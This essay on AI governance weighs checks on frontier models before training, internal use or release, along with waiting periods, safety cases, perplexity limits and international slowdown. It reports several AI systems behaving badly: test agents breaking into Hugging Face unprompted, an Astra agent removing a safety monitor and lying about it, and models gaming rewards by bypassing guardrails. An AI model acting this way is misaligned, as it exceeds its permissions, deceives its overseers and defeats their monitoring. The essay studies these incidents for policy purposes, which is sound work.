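A check before release comes too late to prevent any harm that a model causes while its developer is training it, testing it or using it internally. A company can also check a model before its employees use it, or decide in advance whether to train it. An earlier check can prevent more kinds of harm, but the company has less evidence to base it on.

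### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of unreleased models when agents running on them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Amodei points out in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that the targets were unrelated to the agents' task and that nobody had asked the agents to attack them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

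The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. Even a strict law would have made no difference if it applied only to released models.

OpenAI's agents have already shown a lack of restraint. Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with the same lack of restraint could take over the whole internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He is projecting that ability, and he bases its timing on the general pace of AI progress rather than on a measured trend in this skill.

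Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reported for Axios in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The report draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, but it cannot show what share of employees agree.

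One idea under discussion is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products built with them. This would prevent most misuse by customers, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The Hugging Face break-in, for example, involved no customers.

In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, Toh (2026) also argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to address internal use in their safety plans, but developers can interpret this narrowly. OpenAI's framework for complying with European and Californian law covers the models it has deployed externally, but it covers internal models only "in some cases", where a model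 might get around human oversight.

Internal use is hard to govern partly because outsiders rarely see it. A developer may also use its strongest model to write the software that is supposed to control that model. In October, OpenAI disclosed that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). A rule that covers only release could make the problem worse, because a company could still use a model that failed the test to build the next one.

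### What each check can prevent

| Check before | What the company knows | What it can still prevent | What delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Test results for the finished model, and how it has behaved in internal use | Misuse by customers, and harm from the model's work for them | Customers wait and the company loses sales, but employees can keep using the model |
| Internal use | Test results for the finished model in a sandbox | All of that, plus harm through the company's own systems and the model's influence on its successor | The company's research slows down too |
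| Training | How smaller and earlier models behaved, and forecasts based on them | All of that, plus break-outs during training and theft of the new model's weights | The company has to find other work for its computers, and evidence about the new model arrives later |

Only the decision to start training depends entirely on projection, because the model does not yet exist to be tested. Mistakes at this stage are therefore likely to be larger in both directions. A company may hold back a harmless model or train a dangerous one in an environment that cannot contain it.

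Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) argues for concentrating checks on release. It compares AI companies to drug laboratories, which can work on hazardous compounds because regulators require safety tests before pharmacies sell them. The comparison fits misuse by the public better than it fits agents, because a compound does not leave the laboratory by itself, whereas OpenAI's agents reached another company's systems from inside a test. Drug companies also need permission before they first test a compound on people, which is closer to a check before internal use.

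Companies can reduce the risk of training without giving it up. OpenAI now thinks that developers should train frontier models with no live internet access, and it tests its sandboxes by having teams of its strongest models try to escape from them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that these stricter requirements caused significant costs and delays to frontier research.

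Delaying training also delays the evidence that safety researchers need. Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to act coherently as agents or deceive anyone, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers from them. He thinks current models are strong enough to make the extra time useful. The need for evidence is a good reason not to stop training at the first sign of a conjectured capability, but it does little to justify training a much stronger model before anyone has studied the existing ones.

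Developers can also check a model between stages of training, instead of only deciding at the start whether to train it. This still involves a forecast, but a much shorter one. For example, they can test a pretrained model before they use reinforcement learning to teach it to act with tools. They can also begin with smaller training runs. While OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run was on hold in August, the company used smaller runs to assess the models' behaviour and check its safeguards.

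### Safety cases before reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star" because nobody yet knows how to make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

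Reinforcement learning is a sensible stage for the check. Mills reports that more capable models get better at "gaming" their rewards, sometimes by bypassing safety guardrails. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model more dangerous even if the pretrained version seemed harmless.

A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure. The team responsible for the run explains how it will train the model to behave well, contain it and monitor it. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent with a separate risk assessment, and the training team has to respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, and any one of them can veto the run.

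Once the run starts, it pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI's rule in August was weaker. It expected staff to pause an activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious breach was false. The training run of 20 September continued for two and a half hours after an alert. An automatic pause would probably have stopped it much sooner, provided that staff could not keep a run going just by acknowledging the alert.

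Giving several people a veto makes an unsafe run less likely and a needless stop more likely. If each of three reviewers independently caught half of all unsafe runs, one in eight would get through (0.5^3). If each also wrongly stopped 10% of safe runs, together they would stop 27% of them (1 − 0.9^3). In practice, three people who read the same document will tend to miss the same mistakes, so dissent may be more valuable than a third veto.

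The reviewers work for the company whose run they would be stopping, although OpenAI wants its internal oversight bodies to see the case and auditors to have enough access to verify it. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and some technical staff. He thinks the procedure would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented it, but not enough for a sufficiently advanced model. He worries that a company can work through a list of known risks and still miss the one that matters. He would also count any attempt by a model to misbehave as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it. That seems right for a training check, because a blocked attempt is evidence about what the next, more capable model may try.

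### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei published Part 2 of his essay on 30 November. It goes further than OpenAI's training guidelines because the checks would be law and would apply to every frontier company. Mynavi News (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* set out his five principles in some detail:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they release it. They also disclose serious incidents.
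2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees, much as supervisors do in some banks.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of future ones. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
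5. An agency sets capability thresholds, and it can stop companies from training or deploying models that pass one without matching improvements in safety.

The fifth principle is essentially a legally binding if-then commitment, though Amodei does not propose threshold values. He also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei prefers thresholds because they give companies an incentive to develop safer technology. A company with better safeguards could go ahead sooner, while a limit on compute would hold back all companies equally, whatever their safeguards.

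In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project prefers limits on compute. Lifland thinks any decision to block a model will involve disputed judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is too immature. Regulators can measure compute much more easily than they can decide whether a safety improvement "matches" a new ability. But a limit on compute restricts harmless research along with dangerous research, and companies could partly compensate with better algorithms. Limits on compute are better than thresholds unless regulators can obtain good tests.

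The principles about evaluation are also hard to enforce. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk assessments but does not see how a law could require a report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. He adds that evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have not had the full employee-like access they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

### Waiting periods

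Amodei's waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. If each new model can immediately help design the next, each cycle may be shorter than the last. A fixed wait sets a minimum length for each cycle and gives people time to study a model before it helps design its successor. Companies could still use the model for safety research during the wait.

The wait applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to avoid it by making many small upgrades. Ten successive improvements of 5% compound to about 63%. A regulator would therefore have to compare each model with the last one that completed the wait, not with the version before it. The exemption for safety work also needs limits, because research on making a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful for AI research.

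Lifland estimated that if companies applied a legal wait of 60 to 90 days to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The second delay is presumably longer because companies would go through more waits before reaching that point. Lifland calls the assumptions generous, and the figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

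Anthropic is already trying a shorter wait of 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. Lifland estimates the resulting delay at about two weeks and four weeks if the company kept this up until those milestones. The delay is small, but the trial lets Anthropic find out which research depends on its newest model before a law makes the wait much longer.

The company has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted this and that Anthropic will extend the delay if necessary. By Lifland's estimate, it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, so the run will start later but probably with better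 methods. (Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.)

The delay was also meant to give Anthropic time to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, which those two or three days don't measure. To protect weights from the start, a company needs to have security in place before they exist. A six-week delay could be worthwhile for this even if it did not postpone any ability. To judge whether it was, outsiders would need to know what the company fixed in those weeks. Diario TI reports that Anthropic found and corrected more than 18,000 internal security problems, but the count does not show how serious they were.

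Anthropic has also delayed models at the two later stages. It paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough, and it limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can abandon them at any time.

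### Can perplexity mark a dangerous ability?

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed in OpenAI's essay on perplexity that developers commit to common limits on how far they take training, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring written reasoning.

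Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, endorsed this approach on 30 November. In their post for OpenAI, they call for common thresholds and for evolving limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They want the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on *monitorability*, meaning how reliably people can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

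Starting with monitorability makes sense, because most other safeguards work less well if people can't tell what a model is doing. The condition is also hard to meet at the moment, since OpenAI found that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessors. Using perplexity to decide when the condition should apply is much harder to defend.

A perplexity limit does have the practical advantage that a developer can measure perplexity during pretraining, before the model has any tools, and stop the run when it reaches the limit. Perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on training compute would miss. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

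But perplexity does not reflect the later stages of training, to which Mowshowitz attributes most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. Its models' capture-the-flag scores rose steeply during this period, in autumn 2025, so a limit based on perplexity alone would probably have missed one of OpenAI's clearest warnings about cyber skill.

The size of each step is also unclear, because nobody knows the lowest log-perplexity that a model could reach. A model that falls from 0.80 to 0.70 has removed half of its avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only a fifth if the floor is 0.30. With the scaling exponent of 0.05 used earlier, that fall would take about a million times the compute in the first case and about 90 times in the second. Regulators who set limits at regular intervals of log-perplexity would therefore not know how much improvement they were allowing between one limit and the next.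 Pachocki acknowledges this problem and expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach the floor.

Companies could make their scores comparable, with some effort. Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI‑2 Base model, close to that of the pretrained model behind GPT‑5.6 Sol. The comparison was fair because OpenAI let Microsoft use its test data and both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. A shared standard would need new test data that no developer could train on, kept by someone other than the developers. Even then, equal scores would not show that the two companies' finished models were equally dangerous. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers also object that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

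Perplexity is a reasonable trigger for closer examination but a bad way to separate safe models from dangerous ones. A rule could require a company to pause pretraining when a model reaches an agreed perplexity score, test the model and publish a safety case before continuing. The rule would need a separate trigger for models that become more capable through reinforcement learning or extra inference compute, regardless of their perplexity.

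### Is a national slowdown enough?

Lifland supports several of Amodei's principles but thinks the plan does too little without an international agreement. Lifland expects reducing the risk to a very low level to take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. The AI Futures Project would rather the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused and raced ahead, the project would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

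Amodei believes that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, and he rejects a pause because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But his figures support part of Lifland's objection. In September he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his estimate that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A slowdown of that length in the United States alone would give up the lead unless something also slowed China. Amodei proposes tighter controls on chip exports and on China's remote access to data centres, so his plan depends heavily on how well those controls work.

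An agreement also looks difficult. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that President Trump rejected the September call to slow down to keep the US lead, and that Beijing called it "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the AI Futures Project's plan for a joint pause to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. These are good reasons to doubt a pause will happen soon, but they are not evidence that a national slowdown would be long enough.

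Some legislators want to go further than either side. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Under a permanent ban, regulators would not need to know how long safety research takes, but they would still have to predict which training runs would produce such a system.

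### Who watches the regulator?

Other critics fear the proposed regulator more than the delay. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei's plan would give officials a kill switch without controlling how they used it. He also thinks that if only the richest companies could afford to comply, they could write the rules and shut out newcomers. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes an article in China's state-run Global Times that likewise accused Amodei of wanting "regulatory monopolies".

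Amodei's proposal would partly address these concerns by exempting smaller companies, requiring regulators to follow a defined procedure when they block a model, and keeping companies that comply liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Lifland sees serious problems with giving a government the power to block models, but considers it better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

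The worry that the rules would protect established companies is harder to dismiss. A newcomer would be exempt only until it reached the frontier, when it would start to threaten those companies. They also have most of the data and expertise that an agency would need to set thresholds, so they could push for tests that suit their own models. Public thresholds and evaluators with no financial ties to the developers would reduce this danger. The objection also applies more strongly to expensive licences than to a waiting period, which delays a company but requires little legal work.

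### Falling behind

A company that slows down alone may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter saying that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would require. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

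Company policies reflect the same pressure. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, notes that OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Such a clause may be realistic, but if several companies have one, a single careless release could lower standards at all of them. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the Boeing 737 Max as a precedent. Pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations, and people died as a result.

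It is easy to underestimate how much ground a company loses by waiting alone. If it leads its closest rival by three months, a six-week delay uses up half of that lead. While Anthropic was holding back models this autumn, Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei hopes that responsible companies can pull others along in a "race to the top", because job candidates and customers reward good practices. OpenAI's decision to match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators is some evidence for this. But accepting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, so rivals have less reason to copy the delays.

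If every company had to wait 60 days, none would fall behind its rivals by waiting. Altman and Brockman argue for shared standards on similar grounds, and add that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. But companies may not be able to arrange this among themselves, because Amodei says that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz, but that leaves out other developers at or near the frontier.

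Governments can start developing oversight tools before they know how dangerous the next model will be. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, warn that slowing AI could delay cures for diseases and other large benefits, and they are unsure whether it will be necessary. They recommend preparing now with measures that would do little harm if the fears turned out to be exaggerated. A reliable way to verify that a company is observing a waiting period would be one such measure. It would take time to develop, and without it each company would have to take its rivals' word that they were waiting too.
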